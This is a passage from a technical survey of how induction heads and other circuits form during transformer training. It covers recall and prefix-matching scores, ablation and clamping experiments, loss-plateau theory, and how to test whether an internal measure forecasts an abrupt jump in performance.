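Recall can be perfect even when attention is almost uniform, as with the ideal first-layer matrix of Bietti and colleagues. On a text of 256 tokens, that matrix would have a previous-token score of about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for uniform attention. Multiplying the matrix by ten would raise the score above 0.99.

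In actual training, $W_O^2$ learned its pairs while attention was still close to uniform. Neither attention score can measure this progress, because $W_O^2$ does not affect where its own head attends, but the eigenvalue score could. For 65 tokens and a width of 128, I roughly estimate that it would be about 0.2 when recall is 10%, 0.4 when recall is 40% and 0.6 when recall passes 90%. Random starting weights would typically move it by only about 0.02, because the trace averages over all 65 pairs, so the eigenvalue score might rise clearly above its noise before recall does.

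In large models, a head can attend correctly without copying. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 40-layer model that helps to translate between English, French and German. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20. A head in the same model that copies text literally scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. They suspect that later layers process the translation head's output further, which a score based on the direct effect on the logits would miss. Models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads with high prefix-matching and negative copying scores, whose function is unknown. In the simplified transformer, prefix matching without copying should not arise during training, because the key matrices learn only after $W_O^2$ does.

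Copying without prefix matching is far more common. The ten copying heads in the one-layer model are an example, since such a model cannot form induction heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) computed both scores for all the heads of OPT-66B and tracked how much of each total remained as it removed heads, least important first. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the start, so nearly every head contributed to it. It concludes that prefix matching alone identifies induction heads more cleanly. Similarly, a high recall for an output matrix shows that a head can copy, but not that it is becoming an induction head.

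Without a previous-token head, prefix matching stays near chance, no matter how well the second layer has learned its part of the induction circuit. When Bietti and colleagues froze $W_K^1$, the recall of $W_K^2$ still rose, but that network's prefix-matching score should have stayed low. The gap between the two measures would then indicate that the first layer was the bottleneck.

An induction head does not always need a previous-token head, as the one-layer models with mixed keys showed. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions. The induction head then shifts these positions forward by one and attends there. Such a head can have a high prefix-matching score while recall for the usual target pairs is near chance, because the network has stored different pairs.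 Crosbie and Shutova use the term "behavioural induction heads" because the score does not establish the mechanism.

### Whether high-scoring heads matter

A head can attend to the right token even when the model makes little use of the head's output. Researchers usually test for this with ablation, disabling the head and measuring how much worse the model performs.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested the top induction head in each of eight small open models by replacing its output with zeros and comparing the damage to a copying task with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. The top heads had prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978. Removing the top head did significantly more damage in three models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did as much damage or more. Across the eight models,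 a higher top score went with a larger benefit from context, but the correlation of 0.57 was not significant. Eight models with such similar scores were unlikely to show whether the two are related. Removing one head at a time can also underestimate its importance, because other induction heads may compensate.

Crosbie and Shutova removed more heads at once. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they disabled the 1% or 3% with the highest prefix-matching scores by replacing each head's output with its average over other texts. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers. In one task, the model had to tell letter sequences such as "A B A B" from random ones after ten labelled examples, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

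| Heads affected | Accuracy, 1% of heads | Accuracy, 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Random heads disabled | 85.9% | 79.7% |
| Top induction heads disabled | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Only induction attention blocked | 65.3% | 58.7% |

For the last row, they left the heads in place and only prevented each token from attending to tokens that had followed others similar to it. This did about four fifths as much damage as disabling the heads. The evidence is unusually direct because the intervention removes the attention that the prefix-matching score measures. On a task with pairs of words from different categories, blocking this attention in the top 3% of heads did only a little over half as much damage as disabling them, so the heads also contributed in other ways on that task.

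Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they took each head's average output on normal prompts and inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers. The head's function vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

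The top 2% of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by function vector score. Seven models had no head in both groups, and the overlap in the others was 5 to 15%. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Disabling induction heads might therefore harm performance only because some of them also carry function vectors.

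To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling the remaining function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size.

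When the outcome was the token-loss difference, induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although their lead shrank as models grew. Few-shot accuracy gives the opposite ranking, and this difference explains much of the conflict with the earlier findings on in-context learning.

The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because their score measures a causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention. Yin and Steinhardt reduce this advantage by using separate tasks for scoring and testing. Sparing the top function vector heads also spares any induction head that is important for few-shot tasks, since such a head would probably score well on both measures. Crosbie and Shutova do not control for the overlap, so their top heads may include function vector heads that rely on the same attention pattern. Their letter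 tasks also depend more directly on matching repeated tokens than most language tasks do.

Prefix matching is an imperfect progress measure because a head's score can fall while the model's ability to learn from examples is still improving. In training checkpoints of seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise, and function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had started with high prefix-matching scores, which then declined, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may keep doing induction alongside other work, which would spread their attention and lower the score.

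## Experiments on the parts of an induction circuit

Freezing a matrix, as Bietti and colleagues did, shows what the rest of a network can learn while that matrix stays untrained. In the opposite experiment, the network has a finished part from the first training step, and the experimenter measures how much sooner the jump comes. If the circuit was delayed because that part was slow to learn, most of the delay should disappear.

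### Supplying a finished part

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on an image-labelling task. Each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two pictures again. The network had to give that picture's label. The labels were drawn at random from a set of five for each sequence, so the network could find the answer only in the context. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers.

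Accuracy rose to 50% and stayed there for a while, because the network had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which was correct. Accuracy then climbed to 99.99% as second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they overwrote the output of a part of the circuit with the correct value at every training step and let gradient descent train everything else. The runs below use a circuit with a single second-layer head.

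| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
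| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

The loss declines smoothly only when the model has a single part left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from the interaction of three parts, each of which would develop gradually on its own. These parts correspond roughly to what $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$ do in the simplified transformer.

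The run with clamped previous-token attention tests whether having one part of the circuit early makes the jump happen sooner. This attention was perfect from the first iteration, yet the jump came only slightly earlier or later, depending on which first-layer head was clamped. The previous-token score would have been at its maximum throughout the plateau. The head also has to pass on the previous token in a form that the second layer can read, and the network still had to learn that in this run. In the simplified transformer, fixed random matrices do this from the start, so having $W_K^1$ already learned should make more difference there.

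Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy problem in which the product of three vectors has to match a target. With single numbers in place of vectors, the loss is $\tfrac12(1 - abc)^2$, and $a$ grows at the rate $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.01, this rate is only 0.0001, and they need about 98 units of time to reach 0.5. With one number fixed at 1, the other two need about 4 units, and with two fixed, the last needs 0.7. Finishing one part therefore shortens the plateau a lot, but how long it lasts still depends on the remaining parts. With one number fixed at 1, the other two need about 6 units instead of 4 if they start at 0.001 instead of 0.01.

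*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) extended the approach to a task that networks learn in several phases. When a network was limited to the attention patterns of one phase, its accuracy levelled off at that phase's value. A network that had the final circuit from the start reached 100% accuracy in a single step, so nearly all the time in ordinary training goes into building the circuit.

The data determine which part delays the circuit. Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters in one set of runs and the number of labels in another, and both changes delayed the jump. In clamped runs, more characters slowed only the matching part, and more labels slowed only the copying part. Bietti and colleagues had suspected a similar division from their recall curves, but this experiment is stronger evidence for it because each part formed with the others already finished. The result also means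 that copying can delay the jump even though it usually comes first.

### The same parts in an ordinary run

Recall scores are measured in ordinary training, where no part of the circuit is clamped, and the parts develop differently there. To measure how well the model had learned copying, Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave the induction head perfect attention at each one and computed the loss. Copying improved before the rest of the circuit, which agrees with the recall curves. But its curve had a plateau and a sudden change, whereas in the clamped run the model had learned copying smoothly. In ordinary training, copying gets only a weak gradient until attention settles on the right label.

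Singh and colleagues therefore regard progress measures as correlational, even when computing them involves an intervention at each checkpoint. This applies to recall too, but recall may still show growth that a loss-based measure does not. In the example with three numbers, $a$ doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 about halfway through the plateau. The loss hardly changes, but a score that only compares the correct pair with its competitors could reflect the doubling if the random starting weights are small enough.

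Recall would be difficult to compute for this network because the target vectors would have to be worked out separately for each seed, possibly only after training. Singh and colleagues trained networks from three random seeds, then gave a new network each of the finished first layers in turn. Its second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed than with the other two, because each network stores the previous token in a different subspace.

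The copying part also spans both layers. Three first-layer heads attend to the previous token, and the other five help prepare the values that the second layer copies. Removing those five while holding second-layer attention fixed reduced accuracy to 34%. A recall score that tests the second layer's output matrix on the labels' own embeddings would not measure the contribution of these five heads.

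Clamping has its own weakness, because a part may learn differently alone than alongside other parts. Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task as the only active head, but the head that came second in the full network was the third slowest by itself. Clamping also requires a new training run and uses about three times as much compute per iteration as measuring checkpoints, while recall scores require only the saved weights.

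### An early signal that the circuit does not need

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, tracked measures in an ordinary run and then tested which of them the jump depends on. The network read eight pairs of items and labels, followed by a target item whose label it had to predict. There were 32 possible labels, and many sequences used items that the network had never seen. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier.

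In-context accuracy rose slowly and then jumped. The slow phase fits a simple strategy of randomly picking one of the eight labels in the sequence, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Reddy averaged four measures over 1,000 test sequences and found nearly the same curves for all six random seeds.

| Measure | When it rose |
|---|---|
| First-layer attention to the previous token | At the jump |
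| Second-layer attention from the target to the correct label | At the jump |
| Second-layer attention from the target to all eight labels together | In the slow phase |
| Probability of predicting one of the eight labels | In the slow phase |

The two measures of the induction head itself were not early warning signs. The other two rose early every time, so anyone looking for warning signs would have selected both.

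To test the three attention measures, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model that has only three adjustable numbers, one for each measure, and kept the classifier. This model went through the same abrupt change. Reddy then fixed the number for attention to all labels at zero, and the abrupt change still happened. Attention to all labels was an early and reproducible signal, but it was not necessary for the circuit.

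The experiments supported the fourth measure more strongly. With only eight possible labels, all of them appear in every sequence, so a network gains nothing by picking a label that is present. Without the slow phase, only two of six seeds learned the task in context, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The full network also failed to learn it reliably. Reducing the number of labels also changes the task in other ways, but Reddy's equation for the loss gives a reason to think that the missing slow phase was responsible for these failures.

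The equation describes the circuit with one strength for each part: $s_{\text{prev}}$ for previous-token attention, $s_{\text{match}}$ for matching and $s_{\text{copy}}$ for copying. With $n$ pairs in the sequence and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\ell = \ln\!\big(1 + (n-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-n)\,e^{-z'}\big),$$

$$z = s_{\text{copy}}\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2n}, \qquad z' = s_{\text{copy}}\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2n}, \qquad y = s_{\text{match}}\,\frac{e^{s_{\text{prev}}}}{e^{s_{\text{prev}}}+n}.$$

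Here $y$ is the attention score of the correct label. The correct label's logit exceeds those of the other labels in the sequence by $z$ and those of absent labels by $z'$. Each part is nested inside the next, which is why Reddy uses the term "nested logits".

If all three strengths start at zero, only $s_{\text{copy}}$ has a nonzero gradient. Its size is $(L-n)/\big(L(2n+1)\big)$, or 0.044 for 32 labels and eight pairs, and it comes entirely from the absent labels. When $L = n$, this gradient is also zero, so training starts at a saddle point and small random differences determine the direction it takes. When $L > n$, copying strengthens slowly until the gradients of the other two parts become large, and the loss then drops abruptly.

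In this model $s_{\text{copy}}$ is the margin by which a label's output vector overlaps more with that label's own embedding than with another label's. Recall for copying would therefore reach 1 as soon as $s_{\text{copy}}$ is positive, at the very start of the slow phase, and stay there through the jump. Attention is spread over 17 tokens, so only a seventeenth of the margin reaches the logits. The loss falls from $\ln 32$ (3.47 nats) towards $\ln 8$ (2.08 nats), and is still at 2.33 when the margin is 40. Recall would give the longest possible warning of the jump here, but would not show how near it is.

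### When a simpler solution causes the delay

Picking a label from the context helped Reddy's network because it trained the copying step that the induction head later used. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found an early solution that seems to hinder the learning of the induction head.

Each sequence came from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Most chains had two or three symbols, with transition probabilities drawn at random, and sequences were 100 symbols long. The best prediction after a given symbol uses counts of the symbols that followed it earlier in the sequence. A head that collects these counts is a statistical version of an induction head, since it averages over all earlier matches instead of copying the symbol that followed one of them.

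Two-layer attention-only transformers first predicted all symbols with equal probability. They then predicted each symbol according to its overall frequency in the sequence, and the loss stayed near that level for a long time. The loss then dropped quickly a second time, and the predictions came close to the best possible. Across ten random seeds, the stages were the same but the timing of the drop varied. One-layer transformers never did better than predicting from overall frequencies, even with eight times as much training.

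To see whether the intermediate solution helps, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which every symbol is equally common overall, so frequencies are useless for prediction. The transformers learned much faster and with hardly any plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

They explain this with a reduced model that has one matrix for matching and one list of weights for how far back the first layer looks. After one gradient step from uniform weights, the matching matrix already favours the right pairs. With two symbols, the entries that match a symbol to itself grow about four times as much as the others. The first layer's gradient is misleading at this step, since in a sequence of 100 symbols its main term is 2% stronger for the current position than for the previous one. Looking at the current position without good matching amounts to counting overall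 frequencies, so the first layer initially moves towards this simpler solution. From the second step, when matching has begun to work, the weight for the previous position grows fastest.

Recall scores would capture this order well. After the first step, the matching matrix gets all its pairs right, while the first layer scores zero because it ranks the current position highest. With only two symbols, however, a random matrix gets both pairs right about a quarter of the time. Edelman and colleagues also found less clear evidence for this order in the full transformers. Attention patterns could be part of the reason. Edelman and colleagues note that second-layer attention can look very different from its final form when only the first layer is unfinished, which is a reason to examine the weights instead.

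In the reduced model, the first layer strengthens every odd distance on the way to the right solution, so it attends to symbols three or five positions back as well as the previous one. Edelman and colleagues then found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. A recall score would miss this sign of the coming drop because the pattern is in the weights that rank below the one for the previous position.

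### How long each part takes

These theories show which part learns first but not how long the others take. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* tracks all the parts as they learn together and bounds the time each one takes.

The task again consists of $n$ pairs of items and labels and a query, but all the vectors are new in every sequence. Rotating all the item vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient cannot depend on any particular direction in their space. Each block of each weight matrix must therefore be a multiple of the identity or, for positions, also of a fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's. This reduces a network with $28D^2$ weights, or 7,168 for vectors of length $D = 16$, to the 19 numbers mentioned earlier. The proof assumes that the weights start at exactly zero and that the gradient is averaged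 over all possible data.

The three numbers that form the induction head correspond to Reddy's three strengths. The proof of the time bound assumes that only these three numbers are trainable, that the inputs are perpendicular and that the query is always about the last pair. Under these assumptions, copying reaches a strength of 1/2 first, after a time proportional to $n$. Matching comes second and previous-token attention third, both after times proportional to $n^2$. Evenly spread attention in the second layer weakens the gradient for copying by a factor of order $n$, and evenly spread attention in the first layer weakens the gradient for matching by another factor of order $n$.

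For long contexts, the equations on the plateau simplify to

$$\dot s_{\text{copy}} \approx \frac{1 - s_{\text{copy}}}{n}, \qquad \dot s_{\text{match}} \approx \frac{s_{\text{copy}}\,e^{s_{\text{prev}}}}{2n^2}, \qquad \dot s_{\text{prev}} \approx s_{\text{match}}\,\dot s_{\text{match}},$$

where a dot means the rate of change. It follows that $s_{\text{prev}} = s_{\text{match}}^2/2$, and the remaining equation can be solved for the dates. One unit of time is about one training step at a learning rate of 1.

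| Event | Time for large $n$ | Time for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying reaches 1/2 | $0.69\,n$ | 69 |
| Matching reaches 1/2 | $0.96\,n^2$ | about 9,700 |
| Previous-token attention reaches 1/2 | $1.71\,n^2$ | about 17,200 |
| Main fall in the loss | $2.51\,n^2$ | about 25,000 |

Learning to copy lowers the loss by only half a percent when there are 100 pairs. The loss then stays almost flat until shortly before time 25,000, when it falls within a few hundred time units. All three strengths rise smoothly during the plateau, so the parts develop gradually even though the loss falls abruptly, at least in this idealised case.

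The paper counts the induction head as present once all three strengths exceed 1/2. For 100 pairs, the head would still be almost useless at that point, because the last label would give its item 0.8% of first-layer attention, compared with 0.5% if attention were even. The strengths pass the threshold nearly 8,000 units before the loss falls because the threshold is low, and a higher one would shorten this warning.

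Recall would be uninformative in this model because any positive strength gives a perfect score. When the weights start at zero, copying becomes positive at the first step, matching at the second, and previous-token attention at the third, so all three recall scores would be perfect about 25,000 steps before the loss falls. With random starting weights, recall would rise later, at a time that depends on both the size of those weights and how fast the part learns.

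### Early parts and the date of the jump

The same equations show why a part that forms early can be a poor guide to when the loss will fall. With 100 pairs, the loss takes about 360 times as long to fall as copying takes to reach 1/2. Applying this ratio to sequences of 200 pairs would predict the fall at about 50,000, but it would come at about 100,000. Previous-token attention, the last part to form, gives a shorter warning but a much better estimate, because its ratio is about 1.5 at both lengths.

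Differences between random seeds are a harder test, because context length is the same in every run. If matching starts at a strength of 0.1 in one run and −0.1 in another, the loss for 100 pairs falls at about 23,300 in the first and 27,300 in the second. Copying follows nearly the same curve in both runs until shortly before the loss falls, so its recall cannot be used to predict which run's loss will fall first. A measure of the matching part could be, if it reflects size as well as order.

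The point at which induction heads form in language models can be partly predicted without looking inside the network. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a simple equation that predicts this point from batch size and context size, regardless of model size. How often pairs of adjacent tokens repeat in the data, and how reliably, also had a strong effect. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that induction circuits reached their final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models trained on one collection of web text, but after about 6 billion on another data set, the Pile.

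A recall score is useful as a forecast only if it predicts better than such an equation. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) points out that the equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings and therefore cannot account for differences between seeds. Information from the weights could help predict those differences.

Two studies from January 2026 changed the training data to see what drives induction heads to form. *Patterning* (2026) gave selected tokens more or less weight in the loss. Suppressing them almost entirely prevented induction heads, while amplifying them made the heads form sooner and raised their prefix-matching scores. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, with no concentration around the jump. Influential examples from earlier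 or later stages still contributed to the heads when moved into the window from step 1,400 to 1,500, and the heads kept developing even without 95% of the examples in that window. This supports slow accumulation in a language model trained without supplying or freezing any part of the circuit, but it does not show which part was accumulating.

In models with more layers, researchers must also work out which matrices to score. In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, any two of the heads can form the circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) varied two of the starting values and found that they determine which pair forms it, with sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. The paper describes the outcome as complex to predict. A recall score for one pair of heads might therefore rise early even though another pair goes on to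 complete the circuit.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) questions whether a detectable signal always precedes the change. In its theory of a single attention head, copying with softmax attention appears discontinuously as the amount of training data grows, with no warning in any observable quantity. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, growing fluctuations come before the change. The theory compares networks trained on different amounts of data rather than following one network through training, so it does not contradict the gradual growth in the equations above. It also covers only one head, and the paper names a two-layer transformer, in which a copying head feeds an induction head, as the next case to study.

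## What would show that a measure predicts a jump

A measure can predict a jump in three senses: it may move before the loss does, track something that causes the jump, or let a researcher forecast when the jump will happen in runs that weren't used to design the measure. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. In Reddy's network, attention to all the labels rose before every jump, but the jump could also happen without that rise. A part of the circuit can be necessary for the jump but finish forming so early that its timing is little help in forecasting the jump. A measure can also forecast the jump without tracking a cause of it.

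A single run with frequent checkpoints can show that a measure changes before the jump. To show that the measure explains the jump, a researcher has to intervene on whatever it tracks and see whether the jump moves. To show that it can forecast the jump, the researcher has to test it on new runs, preferably many.

Barak and colleagues require only that a progress measure and the time left until success not be statistically independent, and they point out that trivial measures meet this requirement. Suppose a program looks for the right three of 50 inputs by checking all 19,600 combinations in a fixed order. After 10,000 failures, at most 9,600 checks remain, so the step count alone gives some information about the time left. A useful measure has to predict the time left better than the step count does.

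### A forecasting test

The researcher first defines the jump, for example as the first step at which in-context accuracy is halfway between its plateau and its final value. They then use a set of development runs to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm, estimate the typical lead time, and set the deadline after which an alarm counts as false if no jump has occurred. The definition and these three values stay fixed from then on.

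The new runs should use many random seeds and several settings, including some in which no jump can occur. For induction heads, one such setting is a one-layer transformer, which cannot form the circuit. At each step, the alarm rule may use only the checkpoints saved so far, so it cannot smooth a curve with later ones, which would leak future information into the forecast.

Each run then counts as a hit, a miss (a jump without an earlier alarm), a false alarm or a true negative (no alarm and no jump). For each hit, the researcher also records the lead time and the error in the forecast date.

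These numbers mean little without a comparison to forecasts made from the loss curve alone. While the loss is flat, such a forecast can still use the development runs to estimate when the jump usually happens. Once the loss begins to fall, the forecast can be much more precise, but it comes shortly before the jump. An internal measure is useful if it is more accurate than the first forecast and available earlier than the second.

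A long lead time does not guarantee this. Let $A$ be the step of the alarm and $J$ the step of the jump, and suppose the forecast adds a fixed lead time to $A$. The variance of its error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(J - A) = \mathrm{Var}(J) + \mathrm{Var}(A) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, J).$$

Always guessing the average jump date gives an error variance of $\mathrm{Var}(J)$. The alarm does better only if $\mathrm{Cov}(A,J)$ exceeds half of $\mathrm{Var}(A)$, so runs with late alarms must also tend to jump late. An alarm that comes at the same step in every run predicts the jump no better than the average does, however early it comes.

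### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. In the development runs, the jump usually comes at step 500. Measure X passes its threshold about 450 steps before the jump and measure Y about 100 steps before. A rule based on the loss raises an alarm once the loss drops slightly below its plateau, about 20 steps before the jump. The researcher then trains eight new networks for 2,000 steps each.

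| Run | Alarm from X | Alarm from Y | Alarm from the loss | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 330 | 400 | 420 |
| 2 | 50 | 360 | 455 | 470 |
| 3 | 60 | 400 | 480 | 500 |
| 4 | 50 | 450 | 520 | 540 |
| 5 | 50 | 480 | 565 | 590 |
| 6 | 60 | none | 430 | 450 |
| 7 | 50 | none | none | none |
| 8 | 60 | 610 | none | none |

Measure X raises an alarm before all six jumps, 440 steps ahead on average, but it also raises one in both runs that never jump. Its forecasts are off by 53 steps on average, whereas always guessing step 500, without looking at the networks, would be off by 48.

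Measure Y misses one jump and raises one false alarm. In the other five runs, it forecasts the jump while the loss is still flat and is off by only 8 steps. The loss rule is off by 2 steps, with no misses or false alarms, but it leaves only 20 steps to react. Y is therefore the only measure that adds information beyond the loss curve, although X would look more impressive in a plot of a single run.

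Eight runs are too few to settle much. The loss rule raised no false alarms in the two runs without a jump, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is still 78%. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 runs without a jump, all free of false alarms.

### Weight movement in parity learning

Barak and colleagues' results on a parity task give good reason to expect that a jump can be forecast. They trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights on different random data, and the networks succeeded at similar times. The times varied much more among networks with different starting weights. The starting weights therefore contain much of the information about when a network will succeed.

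In an idealised network that they analysed, the weights even give the exact date. The input is split into three equal blocks, the label is the product of one sign from each block, and the network multiplies three weighted sums, one per block. Suppose all the weights start at 1 and training follows the gradient averaged over all possible data. Then only the three relevant weights change. Each has the same value $v$, with

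$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

The time left is $1 - t = 1/v$. When the relevant weights have doubled, half the training time remains, and when they have grown tenfold, a tenth remains. (At $t = 1$ they become infinite, because the loss in this analysis has no minimum.) With 10,000 signs in each block, the error stays above 49% until $v$ reaches about 35, which takes 97% of the time. So for nearly the whole run, accuracy is useless for predicting when it will end, but the weights predict this precisely.

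Ordinary training is noisier, since every batch also moves the irrelevant weights. The movement of a relevant weight is roughly a steady drift, proportional to $t$, plus a random walk, which grows like $\sqrt{t}$. Irrelevant weights mostly follow just the random walk. Barak and colleagues plotted the largest movement of any weight, and it grew visibly faster than random walks alone would produce. They could also distinguish this case from training on pure noise, where there is nothing to learn.

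The noise run is the kind of control that a forecasting test needs, and it suggests a problem with fixed thresholds. A random walk's typical distance from its start grows with $\sqrt{t}$, so without weight decay the largest movement will eventually pass any fixed threshold, even if the network learns nothing. A threshold that also rises with $\sqrt{t}$ should produce fewer false alarms. In the plots, the loss began to fall only when the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. The gap between them would be a more natural trigger, but computing it requires knowing which inputs matter. Barak and colleagues presented their measure as a preliminary exploration and did not test how accurately it predicts when the jump will happen.

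### Restricted and excluded loss in grokking

For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues used an excluded loss alongside the restricted loss, which keeps only the finished circuit's frequencies. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after exactly those frequencies are removed. Removing them does little harm at first, because a network that has memorised its answers hardly depends on them. The excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

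In the main run, the excluded loss rose during the same flat stretch in which the restricted loss began to fall. The sharp fall in test loss came afterwards, in a phase that Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The timing of the jump therefore depends on how fast the memorised solution disappears and how fast the new one forms. A measure of the new circuit alone could be close to its final value while the test loss is still high.

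Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with four more seeds, and the restricted loss again fell before the test loss in every run. Memorisation was complete after about 1,400 passes in all five runs, although the jump came at different times, so an alarm triggered by the end of memorisation would behave like measure X. The researchers divided the runs into phases by looking at the finished curves, without fixing a threshold beforehand. The five runs therefore support the claim that the restricted loss starts to fall before the jump, but they don't show how accurately an alarm would have predicted when the jump came.

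In their runs without weight decay, the network never generalised, and the excluded loss didn't rise in the run they plotted, so the measure correctly predicted no jump there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the size of the starting weights can also induce or eliminate grokking, so researchers could vary those weights to produce more runs without a jump.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended both measures to the composition of elements in mathematical groups, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Grokking again occurred only after the restricted loss had started to fall. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) directly tests whether such measures give an advance signal. The correct rule in its task is a fixed checkerboard pattern on a 48-by-48 grid, so the measure can be computed without analysing a finished network.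 The comparison uses four runs chosen because they grokked clearly. Because every run ends in a jump, the comparison can reveal lead times but not false alarms.

### Attention during the loss plateau

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) gives stronger evidence that what its measure tracks helps cause the jump. In the main task, a one-layer transformer reads 16 random numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The model trains on new data at every step, so memorisation plays no role. It soon learns to copy the first number, and the loss then stays almost flat until the model suddenly learns to compute the sums.

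They measured the share of attention that goes to the right positions,

$$\frac{\sum_{(t,s) \in \mathcal{C}} |a_{ts}|}{\sum_{t,s} |a_{ts}|},$$

with $a_{ts}$ again for the attention from position $t$ to position $s$, and $\mathcal{C}$ for the pairs of positions that the correct solution needs. The absolute values are there because the model omits the softmax, which allows negative attention. This share rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150 it increased notably while the loss barely fell.

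Gopalani and Hu then intervened by multiplying the attention on the correct positions by a constant from a chosen step onwards. A factor of 10 made the network solve the task sooner, whether they applied it from the start or from step 25, 50 or 75. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau considerably. In another experiment, they took the embeddings and attention weights from a trained network and retrained only the later layers, which eliminated the plateau. The plateau remained when they supplied a trained feed-forward network, or trained embeddings together with the output layer.

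These results identify attention as the bottleneck in this task, much as the clamping experiments did for parts of the induction circuit. They are less informative about when the jump will happen. Multiplying attention by 10 also strengthens the gradients that pass through those positions, so the speed-up does not show how many training steps remain when the attention share reaches, say, 0.2. Gopalani and Hu found abrupt learning across seven algorithmic tasks, but they did not set a threshold for predicting a jump or compare predicted with actual jump times.

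### Knowing the circuit beforehand

All these measures rely on knowledge of the solution, so one could object that they explain jumps only in hindsight. The strength of this objection depends on where the knowledge came from.

If a measure relies on information from the end of the same run, as the restricted loss does with its five frequencies, it could not have predicted the jump during training. Other seeds ended up with different frequencies, so those from one run can't be used for another.

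This problem does not arise if the knowledge came from earlier runs. Someone who has seen one network add by rotating around a circle can look for rotation in the next one. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of their measure that does this by computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value. Its curves were broadly similar to the original ones. This version needs no information from the end of the run, and neither do recall scores in the simplified transformer.

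Monitoring a known circuit cannot predict a capability that nobody has studied. It can also miss a jump if a new network solves the task in another way, since the measure would then stay low throughout.

Choosing among many measures is a subtler form of hindsight. Suppose a researcher tries measures unrelated to the jump on five development runs. Each measure has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking the runs correctly by jump date. With 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one does so is about 15%, and with 100 it is 57%. The simplest protection is to test the chosen measure on new runs, where one that fitted by luck will probably fail.

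### Measures that need no known circuit

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient, which describes how much the weights near a solution can change without raising the loss. Near a minimum, the volume of the region where the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above its minimum value shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient.

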